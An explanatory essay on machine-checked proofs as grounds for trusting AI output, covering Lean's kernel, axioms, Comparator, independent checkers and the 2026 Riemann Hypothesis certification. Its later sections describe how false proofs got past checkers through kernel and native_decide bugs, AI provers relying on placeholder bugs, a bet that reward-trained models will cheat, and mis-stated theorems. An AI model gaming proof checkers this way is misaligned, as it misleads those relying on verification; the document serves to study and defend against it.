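# Machine-checked proofs and tested theories as grounds for trusting AI output

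## What does it take to trust a claim without trusting its source?

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof written in a formal language so that a computer program can check each step. A tested theory is a general claim about the world whose consequences people have compared with observations. Both can give a reader grounds for believing something without knowing anything about who came up with it. This matters in practice now that AI systems produce proofs and scientific hypotheses in large numbers. A checked proof gives stronger grounds because it establishes its theorem permanently, given the axioms, while a theory that has passed every test so far can still fail the next one.

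The proposer of a claim is whoever or whatever puts it forward, whether a person, an AI system or a plain search program. One such program was BACON, early software that generated equations to fit tables of numbers and so rediscovered forms of well-known scientific laws, as King recounts in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). The checker is a procedure that accepts or rejects the claim without relying on the proposer's honesty or skill. A referee who accepts a paper because its author is famous is not a checker in this sense, and neither is a second AI system whose approval has to be taken on faith.

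### Finding and checking

Finding an answer can take far more work than checking it. A hard sudoku may take an hour to fill in and a minute to check.

In October 2026, The Indian Express used the claim that the sum of two even numbers is always even to explain what mathematicians want from a proof. A computer could check a billion pairs without finding an exception, but this would not prove the claim, which covers infinitely many pairs. A pattern can hold for many cases and then fail. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41.

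A proof can show that the sum of any two even numbers is even. An even number is, by definition, twice some whole number, so we can write the two numbers as 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2m + 2n, which equals 2(m + n), and that is again twice a whole number. This argument works for any whole numbers m and n, so it covers every pair of even numbers. Every proof runs from definitions and axioms (accepted starting points) to a conclusion. Each step must follow from earlier ones by a rule of logic, so the proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

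In practice, it has mattered a good deal who wrote a proof, because people have had to check proofs themselves, with limited time. The mathematician Thomas Hales found a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. It ran to hundreds of pages plus extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of it, and Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

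A proof assistant makes it possible to trust a claim without trusting its source. It is software in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs in a formal language, and it checks the proofs mechanically. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research, appears most often in current AI work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that the kernel, which does the final checking, is deliberately small so that people can audit it. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, describes a formally verified proof as one whose correctness no longer depends on "the reputation or the diligence of its author".

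Formalizing a proof used to take a great deal of work. Hales estimates that formalizing his own took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines of proof script. AI systems have sharply reduced the labor. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude had translated an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. The result was 13 million lines long, which nobody is going to read, so anyone who uses it has to rely on the mechanical check.

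AI systems have also sped up the finding of results, and checking has not kept pace. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presented ten results on long-standing open problems. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, which it had given roughly 4,000 problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI said an average result used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time, whereas experts typically need months or years to review a major result.

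The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because a sign error in one had invalidated an argument on which the other two depended. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported that the company also revised 14 other manuscripts. Of the 719 remaining top-line results, 300 (about 42%) had a formalization in Lean. For the others, a reader can work through the paper, wait for someone else to do so, or take OpenAI's word. Working through the paper may not be feasible. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out.

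Tao expects that if AI tools soon handle a reasonable share of research-level mathematics, and policy and culture don't change, AI-generated proofs will pile up faster than anyone can verify them. October's release looks like an early example.

Mathematics is the favourable case. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, separates problems by whether an easy, exact check exists. When one does, the main difficulty is finding the result. For other problems, including most scientific hypotheses, the limiting step becomes verifying that an idea is correct, new and worth pursuing. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Anyone can run a candidate program, and a kernel can check a formal theorem, but open-ended theory still takes a lot of human verification.

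### Claims about the world

An empirical theory is a general claim about how some part of the world behaves. Kepler's third law, which Johannes Kepler published in 1619, is a conveniently small one. It relates how far a planet is from the Sun to how long the planet takes to go round: the square of the orbital period is proportional to the cube of the distance. Since orbits are ellipses, "distance" means the semi-major axis, half of the ellipse's longest diameter. With the period P in years and the distance a in astronomical units (one unit, or AU, is roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun), the law takes the form in which UNLV's *Kepler's third law* gives it:

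P² = a³

Checking the law takes two measured numbers for a planet other than Earth, because in these units both sides equal 1 for Earth whether or not the law is true. HyperPhysics' *Planetary Data*, a reference table, lists Jupiter at 5.205 AU with a period of 11.86 years. To check the law, one squares the period, cubes the distance and compares the results. They need not agree exactly, because measurements have errors and the formula is itself an approximation. Nave, in *Kepler's Laws*, says it serves well because the Sun's mass is so dominant. So even for one planet, someone has to decide how closely the results must agree.

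Kepler's law also covers planets that are not in the table. As with the billion pairs of even numbers, checking the listed cases leaves others unchecked, but here no argument like 2(m + n) covers the rest. One can derive Kepler's law from Newton's law of gravitation, but then Newton's law needs checking. King says that proof establishes mathematical claims and physical experiment establishes empirical ones, though "establishes" is a strong word for what an experiment does.

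Scientists draw predictions from the theory. A prediction is a statement about a particular observation that follows from the theory and could turn out wrong. If someone discovers a body circling the Sun at 4 AU, Kepler's third law gives it a period of 8 years, since 8² and 4³ are both 64.

A statistical test is a rule for judging a prediction against measurements, which are never exact. Suppose astronomers measure the new body's period with a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.1 years. A simple test would reject the law if the measured period is more than two typical errors from the predicted 8 years, that is, below 7.8 or above 8.2 years. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, this rule rejects a true law about one time in twenty. The test is a checker in the sense that anyone can calculate this rate before any observations are made, and the rate is the same whether the law came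 from Kepler, a student or a language model.

Testing a prediction gives less assurance than a proof assistant does. A measured period of 8.05 years would pass, but it would also pass under a rival law that predicts 7.95 years, which is one reason passing a test does not establish a theory. It also matters who runs the test. King remarks that nature is honest, meaning that the physical world is not trying to deceive the scientist. That is true of planets, but a proposer could still time five bodies and report only the one that fits.

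### Three questions

People often say that a computer has "checked" a scientific result, and the phrase can cover very different things. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, separate three questions:

1. Does the proof establish the formal statement, that is, the exact claim as written in the proof assistant's language?
2. Does the formal statement express the argument that its author intended?
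3. Do the assumptions suit the real system under study?

A proof assistant checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. Everything else on the list requires scientific judgment and, for claims about nature, evidence.

Their example is a particle that moves along a line. They define it in Lean by a positive mass and a velocity, define its kinetic energy as ½mv², and prove that this energy is never negative. Lean checks that the conclusion follows from those definitions. Someone who knows the physics has to judge whether the definitions capture what a physicist means by a slow-moving particle. They omit charge and spin, for example, which doesn't matter in this calculation but would in others. Experiments are needed to test whether the model describes an actual particle.

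Verification means checking that a conclusion follows from stated definitions and assumptions, while validation means checking that those definitions and assumptions describe the intended system and that the model fits observation. Krippendorf and colleagues warn that validation does not come with the guarantees of theorem proving. Lean will accept a correct proof even if the theorem does not describe the intended system.

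This can happen even with a claim about even numbers. Suppose someone asks an AI system to formalize the claim that the sum of any two even numbers is even, and it writes: for every even number a, the number a + a is even. The proof succeeds, but the statement covers only pairs in which both numbers are the same. The original claim still lacks a faithful formalization, which is a formal statement that matches what the informal claim was meant to say. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that comparing a statement with a claim is a much smaller task than checking a proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter. In pure mathematics, the question of whether the definitions match a real system hardly arises, since the definition determines what even numbers are.

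The important question about Kepler's law is whether planets obey it. Someone could prove in Lean, in a few lines, that if P² = a³ then a planet at 4 AU has a period of 8 years. The proof would be correct, but it would not answer that question because it assumes the law.

The gap between what a tool checked and what its user claims exists for statistical tests too. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes a paper's claim from the artefact that is run (a formal theorem, a statistical script) and from the resulting verdict, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05". A verdict of p < 0.05 means that, if the hypothesis under test were true, a result at least this extreme would occur less than one time in twenty. If the tool is sound, the verdict is reliable about the artefact. But if the script used a different subset of the data from the one the paper describes, the verdict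 is correct for the subset it used and is not about the paper's claim.

Comparing claim and artefact is also harder here than with the even numbers. According to *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026), ordinary scientific claims such as *a treatment had no significant effect* and *the measured spectrum is consistent with the calculated one* have no canonical mathematical model. Their meaning depends on units, probability distributions and sampling assumptions, and on thresholds that a field may never have written down. The threshold of two typical errors in the Kepler example is one such convention, but particle physicists wait for five before they announce a discovery.

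## How does a proof assistant make the author of a proof irrelevant?

Lean separates finding a proof from checking it. A person, a language model or some other program finds the proof and submits it in Lean's formal language. The kernel then checks the whole proof without any information about who or what found it, so it accepts a correct proof and rejects a flawed one whether the source is a famous mathematician or a chatbot.

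### One theorem from start to finish

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 5, for instance, has the type `Nat`, the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A statement is also a type, and its proofs are the terms (expressions) of that type. Logicians call this the Curry–Howard correspondence. For example, `1 + 1 = 2` is a type, and the term `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", has that type because both sides compute to the same number. `1 + 1 = 3` is also a type, but nobody can construct a term of it unless Lean's logic contains a contradiction. Proving a theorem therefore means constructing a term of the right type, and checking a proof means computing the term's type and comparing it with the statement.

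Take the claim about even numbers again: for any whole numbers m and n, some whole number k satisfies 2m + 2n = 2k. Here is the theorem in Lean, for natural numbers:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) : ∃ k, 2 * m + 2 * n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨m + n, (Nat.mul_add 2 m n).symm⟩
```

The first line states formally that for any natural numbers m and n, there exists (∃) a k with the required property. The second line is the proof, a term with two parts inside the angle brackets. The first part is a value for k, namely m + n, and the second is a proof that this value works. The second part uses `Nat.mul_add`, a theorem in Lean's library that a(b + c) = ab + ac for all natural numbers. Applied to 2, m and n, it gives a proof of 2(m + n) = 2m + 2n, and `.symm` swaps the two sides of the equation.

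The kernel checks that m + n can serve as k, which must be a natural number. Since m and n are natural numbers, so is m + n. Substituting m + n for k in the statement leaves 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) to prove. The kernel computes the type of the second part of the proof, finds the same equation and accepts the proof.

If the second line had given m * n as the value for k, the equation to prove would have been 2m + 2n = 2mn. The second part doesn't have that type, so Lean would report an error. It would do so even though the equation holds when m and n are both 2 (each side is 8), because the kernel compares types and doesn't try out numbers.

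The finished proof is also a function. Given 3 and 5, it returns a proof that 6 + 10 is even, so two lines of code cover infinitely many pairs. `Nat.mul_add` has its own proof term, and so does every theorem it uses, down to the definitions of number, addition and multiplication. Longer proofs use Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, gives its size as nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code.

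### Why the search needs no trust

Few people write proof terms by hand. They use tactics, which are commands that build the term for them:

```lean
theorem even_add_even' (m n : Nat) : ∃ k, 2 * m + 2 * n = 2 * k := by
  refine ⟨m + n, ?_⟩
  omega
```

The word `by` starts a tactic proof. The next line supplies m + n, and `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic on whole numbers, completes the proof. The term that `omega` builds is longer than the handwritten one and tedious to read.

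If a bug in `omega` produced a term with a wrong step, the kernel would reject the term. A buggy tactic can waste a user's time, but it can't get a false theorem past a working kernel. *Trust*, a note on what Lean users have to rely on, makes the general point that a tactic can be as complicated as its author likes without adding to what a user must trust. The same is true of a language model, whether it writes the term directly, writes tactics that build the term, or makes a thousand attempts of which 999 fail.

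The idea goes back to the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who started the proof assistant Automath in the late 1960s. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it produces complete proof objects that can be checked by a small program independent of the software that found the proof. A sceptic who doesn't trust Lean's own kernel can therefore write another checker and run it on the same proof object.

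### Axioms and `sorry`

An axiom in Lean is a term that the kernel accepts without a proof. Lean's logic has three standard ones:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: if someone forms a new type by lumping related things together, as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, the related things become equal in the new type.
- `Classical.choice`: given that a type is not empty, one may pick an element of it. Lean's library uses this axiom in deriving the ordinary rule that every proposition is either true or false.

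Users can declare more axioms, including false ones. A user who declares `axiom oops : 1 + 1 = 3` can use it to prove any statement, and the proof assistant will accept the proof.

A much more common way to get an unproved theorem is `sorry`. This is a placeholder that Lean accepts, with a warning, as a proof of any statement whatsoever. Mathematicians use it all the time when they want to fix the outline of an argument and fill in the pieces later. The danger is that a theorem with a complete-looking proof may use a lemma whose proof is `sorry`. The following command finds such cases:

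```lean
#print axioms even_add_even
```

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom that a theorem rests on, including those it inherits from other theorems. For the theorem about even numbers, it lists none beyond Lean's three standard axioms. If the list contains `sorryAx`, the proof or a result it depends on has a gap. The entry `Lean.trustCompiler` means that the proof relies on the result of a compiled program without the kernel redoing the calculation. Any other nonstandard axiom is an extra assumption, and the theorem is only as trustworthy as that assumption.

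### Checking a proof from a stranger

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which go out of their way to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. Its advice is a ladder of four checks:

| Check | What it catches | What the reader still takes on trust |
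|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | Gaps or `sorry` in the theorem itself, honest bugs in tactics | The honesty and care of whoever wrote the imported files, and their axioms |
| `#print axioms` | `sorry` and extra axioms anywhere underneath | The honesty of whoever wrote the imported files |
| lean4checker, which replays the stored proofs through the kernel | Theorems that someone slipped in without a kernel check | That nobody has tampered with the stored files or the computer |
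| Comparator | Code that changes the meaning of the statement or attacks the computer | The statement file, the sandbox, Comparator itself, Lean's logic and the kernels in use |

At every level, someone also has to judge whether the formal statement says what people take it to say.

The last row exists because a Lean file is a program, and building it can run arbitrary code that could delete files or interfere with later checks. Lean also lets users define their own notation, so a line that looks like a famous conjecture may mean something else in that file. So it isn't safe to just read a stranger's file and look for check marks.

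Comparator gets round this by never relying on the stranger's copy of the statement. Its documentation on Reservoir, the registry of Lean packages, sets out the steps:

1. The person who wants the proof writes a trusted file, the challenge, with the statement and `sorry` in place of a proof. For the theorem above it would be the first line of the code followed by `sorry`.
2. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox, where code can read files but can write almost nowhere outside the project's build folder. It then exports the result as plain data.
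3. It builds and exports the stranger's file, the solution, in the same way. The export contains statements, definitions and proof terms, but no code that could run.
4. It compares the theorem in the two exports. Every definition that the statement uses must be the same in both.
5. It checks the axioms behind the solution's theorem against a permitted list. In the sample configuration on Reservoir these are the three standard ones.
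6. It replays the solution in the kernel.

If all of this succeeds, the stranger's file has proved the challenger's statement, and nobody needs to have read the file. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization uses Comparator to judge submissions.

### More than one kernel

The kernel is itself software, and researchers found several faults in Lean's kernel and its rivals during 2026. One remedy is for several people to write kernels separately. Examples include Nanoda, written in Rust, and Mario Carneiro's lean4lean. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing ground, had 36 checkers by early December 2026. A false proof would be accepted only if it exploited a fault shared by every checker in use. *Trust* pictures the checkers as circles in a Venn diagram, where a user relies only on the overlap being free of faults.

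The overlap may be bigger than it looks, though. Two programmers who work from the same description of Lean's logic can misread it in the same way. If the logic itself contained a contradiction, every flawless kernel would accept a proof of a false statement.

There are reasons to think the logic is sound. Hales cites a 1997 paper in which B. Werner showed how to translate standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's. Werner also translated a version of that type theory back into set theory, with extra axioms for some very large infinite sets. But these translations don't guarantee that a particular program is correct.

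A verified checker, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, deals with both worries. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, built one called con-leche and tells its history in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026).

In his first attempt, at the end of July 2026, he asked Claude to adapt nanoda so that the program would justify each step in set theory as it ran. The program assigned a set to every Lean expression. When it simplified one expression to another, it had to prove that both stood for the same set. When it concluded that a term had a certain type, it had to prove that the term's set was a member of the type's set. In the usual version of this translation, a false statement corresponds to the empty set, which has no members. So if every accepted term's set is a member of its type's set, no accepted term can prove a false statement.

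The attempt got through a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical, and Breitner abandoned it. Con-leche has a single proof that covers every run of the program, so the checker doesn't have to produce a justification for each step.

The guarantee is still relative. It assumes that set theory is consistent, that the check of con-leche's own correctness proof was sound, and that the compiler and the computer worked properly. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out an absolute guarantee, because a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Most mathematicians already rely on set theory, however, so assuming its consistency is nothing new for them.

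### The Riemann Hypothesis

In November 2026 these tools were applied to a proof that no one could have refereed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and the positions of these zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines, but no conventional paper.

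He claimed little for the text or his own command of it. Mint quotes him as presenting "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he later wrote, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles." A paper submitted with those remarks would have fared badly with a referee.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Two organisations endorsed their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026): the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library. The statement follows four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posed eight days before the release in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena.

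**Is the formal statement right?** Alpöge took the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it. Its two lines mean that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The hypothesis has always left out the negative even numbers, which are called the "trivial" zeros. The formal statement also excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, while a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. A number theorist can therefore quickly check the statement that the seventeen million lines of proof establish, provided that Mathlib's definition of the zeta function is also right.

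**Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and obtained the same exported proof file. Andrew Sutherland of MIT logged his checks hour by hour on a public page, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), where he reports that all 175,187 modules of the library compiled with no errors. Compiling can be an obstacle. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

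To check that the code proves the intended statement, volunteers wrote a separate challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche each matched the statement in this file with the theorem in Alpöge's library. The challenge file also contains four other theorems, including the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

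**Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean?** The theorems rest only on the three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the full export, about 62 gigabytes, in just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche accepted it in three and a quarter minutes on 64 threads. Lean4lean accepted every module, although five first hit the default step limit and needed a second run.

The proof was certified before every check had finished. The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that checked the exported proof. Sutherland had replayed each module through that kernel by the evening of 20 November, but his own replay of the full export was still running on 22 November, according to the Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). The versions of con-leche and con-ron (the other verified checker) that came with Lean at the time could neither accept nor reject the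 proof, because it uses a kind of definition that they did not support, so Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo used it for a separate check. An AI from the company that produced the proof therefore helped to operate the checkers. Sutherland published the exported proof, the logs, the commands and the digital fingerprints of the files, so readers don't have to take Claude's report on faith. If they did, Claude's involvement would be a serious objection. Anyone with a computer that has about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche run in a few minutes.

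The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the proof could be wrong only if all of the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. The proof could also fail because of a fault in Mathlib's statement or in Lean's logic, but neither seems likely, since experts had examined the short statement and the verified checkers address the logic.

### Twelve referees and four years

Twelve referees spent four years reviewing Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which he and Samuel Ferguson finished in 1998, and then declared themselves 99% certain that it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales wanted more certainty, so he announced Flyspeck, a project to formalize the proof, in January 2003 and completed it in August 2014.

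The day it took to certify Alpöge's proof isn't quite comparable with those sixteen years. Most of the work on Flyspeck went into translating a proof for human readers into a formal one, whereas Alpöge's proof was already written in Lean. The volunteers could also use Mathlib and a set of checkers that had taken other people years to build.

A fairer comparison is with a rival proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced hours after Alpöge's announcement. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written the 900-page draft without AI assistance and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. They were still working through it in the days after Alpöge's release.

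Unlike a kernel, however, the twelve referees who read Hales's paper could have explained how the argument went and which parts worried them. On 21 November the certifiers had full confidence in Alpöge's theorem and looked forward to other people explaining the ideas behind it.

### How things stand

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. It has about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a more readable one. The next day Rubinstein ran Comparator on the compact edition with six kernels: Lean's default kernel, a stricter "paranoid" version of it, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six accepted it after five hours. He ran Comparator without its sandbox because his computing cluster didn't permit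 it, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result.

By 30 November nobody had confirmed an error in the original proof, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. The company Axiom Math had announced an extension to a wider class of zeta functions. An independent check found that the extension compiles but depends on three extra axioms, openly declared by Axiom Math, that stand in for theorems from the literature. Until someone confirms that these axioms match the published theorems, the extension is less well established than Alpöge's result, even though Lean accepts both.

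The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, but it requires publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. On 22 November its website still listed the problem as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

Meanwhile, mathematicians are trying to find out why the theorem is true. Two reconstructions in ordinary mathematical language run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI systems did much of the writing, and by the end of November no independent person had reviewed either in full. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page working draft that he wrote with Claude and two other AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions stated in classical terms. It doesn't prove any of the thirteen outright, and it refers the reader to the Lean code for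 some of what it needs.

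## Where can a machine-checked proof still mislead?

The volunteers who certified the Riemann Hypothesis proof took precautions against a bug in a checker and against a theorem that doesn't mean what people think it means. Both problems occurred in other proofs in 2026, and wrong statements were far more common than checker bugs.

### A false disproof that two checkers accepted

According to the Collatz conjecture, you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

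On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, made with AI assistance, that appeared to prove the conjecture false. The file contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda accepted the proof.

The proof exploited a bug in the kernel, which Leonardo de Moura explained in a postmortem. The user skybrian quotes the postmortem at length on the discussion site Tildes, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug concerned inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. A tree, for example, can be a label together with a list of smaller trees. The tree type then occurs inside another type, the list, and the kernel handles this nesting by generating an auxiliary type and checking that. If the outer type had a parameter that its members never used, the parameter vanished from the auxiliary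 type, and the kernel never checked the expression the user had supplied for it. A badly formed expression there could lead to a proof of `False`, from which Lean can prove anything. De Moura classed this as a programming mistake in the kernel, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz file to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour later and released it the same day in Lean 4.32.2. According to Lean's release note, the bug worked even against people who used Comparator.

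Nanoda didn't have this bug, but it failed to verify a type name in one kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had reported that fault, and nanoda's maintainers had fixed it, a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. The Collatz proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the spot that Lean's kernel didn't check. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, although he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had only just become available.

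Lean4lean, the third kernel in common use, had the same bug as the official one because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code. So the three kernels contained only two separate versions of the relevant check.

The Lean Kernel Arena now keeps the case as a public test. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* lists results for 19 programs, 15 of which reject the file. Two give no verdict. The two that accept it are an old official kernel and a program that reads the file without checking it.

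### Other faults found in 2026

Six days before the Collatz repair, Lean 4.32.1 fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's release note, such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, and Comparator users were safe.

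The Collatz case prompted a wider review. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list a dozen changes to the kernel. Some fix bugs that could have let the kernel accept a false theorem, while others only make it stricter. Besides the Collatz bug, one of the listed faults could get past Comparator unless the user also ran an external checker. On 21 August, Lean 4.33.1 closed another gap in the checks on inductive types.

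In September, the security company Trail of Bits reported a fault outside the kernel. Its engineers had been using GPT-5.6 to try out a code-review tool. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presents a few lines of Lean that appear to prove the theorem, which had taken Claude 13 million lines, and the editor shows its blue check marks.

The fault came from a function that cuts a piece out of a text. Lean has a logical definition of this function, which it uses in proofs, and compiled code that runs faster. For a piece starting at an extremely distant position, the logical definition returned an empty text and the compiled code returned the whole text. A tactic called `native_decide` lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code. Trail of Bits could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty, and from this contradiction "prove" Fermat's theorem.

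Running `#print axioms` on this "theorem" lists an extra axiom that `native_decide` added, which reveals the trick. The Lean team merged the first part of the fix about three hours after the report and the rest five days after it.

### Does the author matter after all?

A kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, but the author affects which false proofs reach the kernel. A mathematician's honest mistake falls at a more or less random place, so it would pass only if it happened to hit a kernel bug. A system that tries thousands of variants until one passes is in effect also searching for bugs, and it will find one if that is easier than finding a proof.

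This has already happened on a small scale, without apparent malice. Rute (2025) started a discussion on the Lean community's forum, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, in which one participant recalled a problem with DeepSeek-Prover V2, a proof-writing model. Some of the proofs in its paper had worked only because of a bug in an old version of Lean, which could fill a gap with the placeholder `sorry` without warning. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs from one model on one benchmark because they relied on a placeholder of this kind. Checking the axiom list would have caught the DeepSeek proofs too.

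A second checker gives less protection against an author who is searching for faults in the checkers. If two checkers each wrongly accept one accidental false proof in a million, and their faults are unrelated, both would accept only one in a trillion. Those rates can't be multiplied when the author is looking for faults, because a single file can exploit both checkers, as the Collatz file did. Lean (2026) correctly argued in a June presentation that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone, but in July both kernels accepted the Collatz file, so there was no disagreement to expose the bugs.

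De Moura concluded more narrowly that an independent kernel still helps, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels. Fixing either bug would have stopped the Collatz file.

Updating proof tools can break existing proofs, however. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) found that moving collections of existing Lean proofs to one common version of Lean and Mathlib eliminated 20% of the theorems in a sphere-packing project and 67% of a set of solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A proof that stops compiling after an update isn't necessarily wrong, but somebody has to repair it before the newer tools can verify it.

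*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, records a $256 bet on how long a fake proof could survive among experts. One author, Max, expects that within a year an AI-generated Lean proof will pass Comparator, draw at least two experienced Lean programmers into discussing it, and still take 48 hours or more to expose. He reasons that training which rewards a model for accepted proofs also rewards cheating. The other author, Thomas, who reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative, bets against him. He also expects models to cheat, but thinks that a doctored proof will look wrong under at least one kind of inspection. For instance, if someone writes out the malformed definition from the Collatz file as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

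The Collatz file doesn't settle the bet because, according to the post, Kumar used the bug knowingly, as a cheeky way to launch his company, and anyone who reviewed the file could find the trick. Thomas also concedes that his analysis barely applies to theorems whose trusted statement is itself wrong, an error that work on the kernel can't fix.

### Proving the wrong theorem

Christian Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, in its modern form, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A faithful formal statement is short:

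```lean
theorem goldbach (n : Nat) (h : 2 < n) (he : n % 2 = 0) :
    ∃ p q, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p + q = n
```

`n % 2` is the remainder when n is divided by 2, so `he` is the assumption that n is even. Any one of three small changes makes the theorem provable in one line.

One can **weaken** the conclusion, here by forgetting that q must be prime:

```lean
theorem weakened (n : Nat) (h : 2 < n) (he : n % 2 = 0) :
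    ∃ p q, Nat.Prime p ∧ p + q = n :=
  ⟨2, n - 2, Nat.prime_two, by omega⟩
```

The proof takes 2 and n − 2. For n = 10 it offers 2 + 8, which isn't what Goldbach had in mind.

One can make the theorem **vacuous** by giving it a condition that nothing satisfies. Suppose the author types `n % 2 = 2` where `n % 2 = 0` belongs. A remainder after division by 2 is always 0 or 1, so the theorem is about no numbers at all, and Lean accepts a proof that merely points out the impossible condition:

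```lean
theorem vacuous (n : Nat) (h : 2 < n) (he : n % 2 = 2) :
    ∃ p q, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p + q = n :=
  absurd he (by omega)
```

Or one can **define the difficulty away**. Here the author writes a new definition of "prime" and uses "there exists" (∃) where it needs "for all" (∀):

```lean
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop := ∃ d, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p

theorem definedAway (n : Nat) (h : 2 < n) (he : n % 2 = 0) :
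    ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ p + q = n :=
  ⟨1, n - 1, ⟨1, fun _ => Or.inl rfl⟩, ⟨1, fun _ => Or.inl rfl⟩, by omega⟩
```

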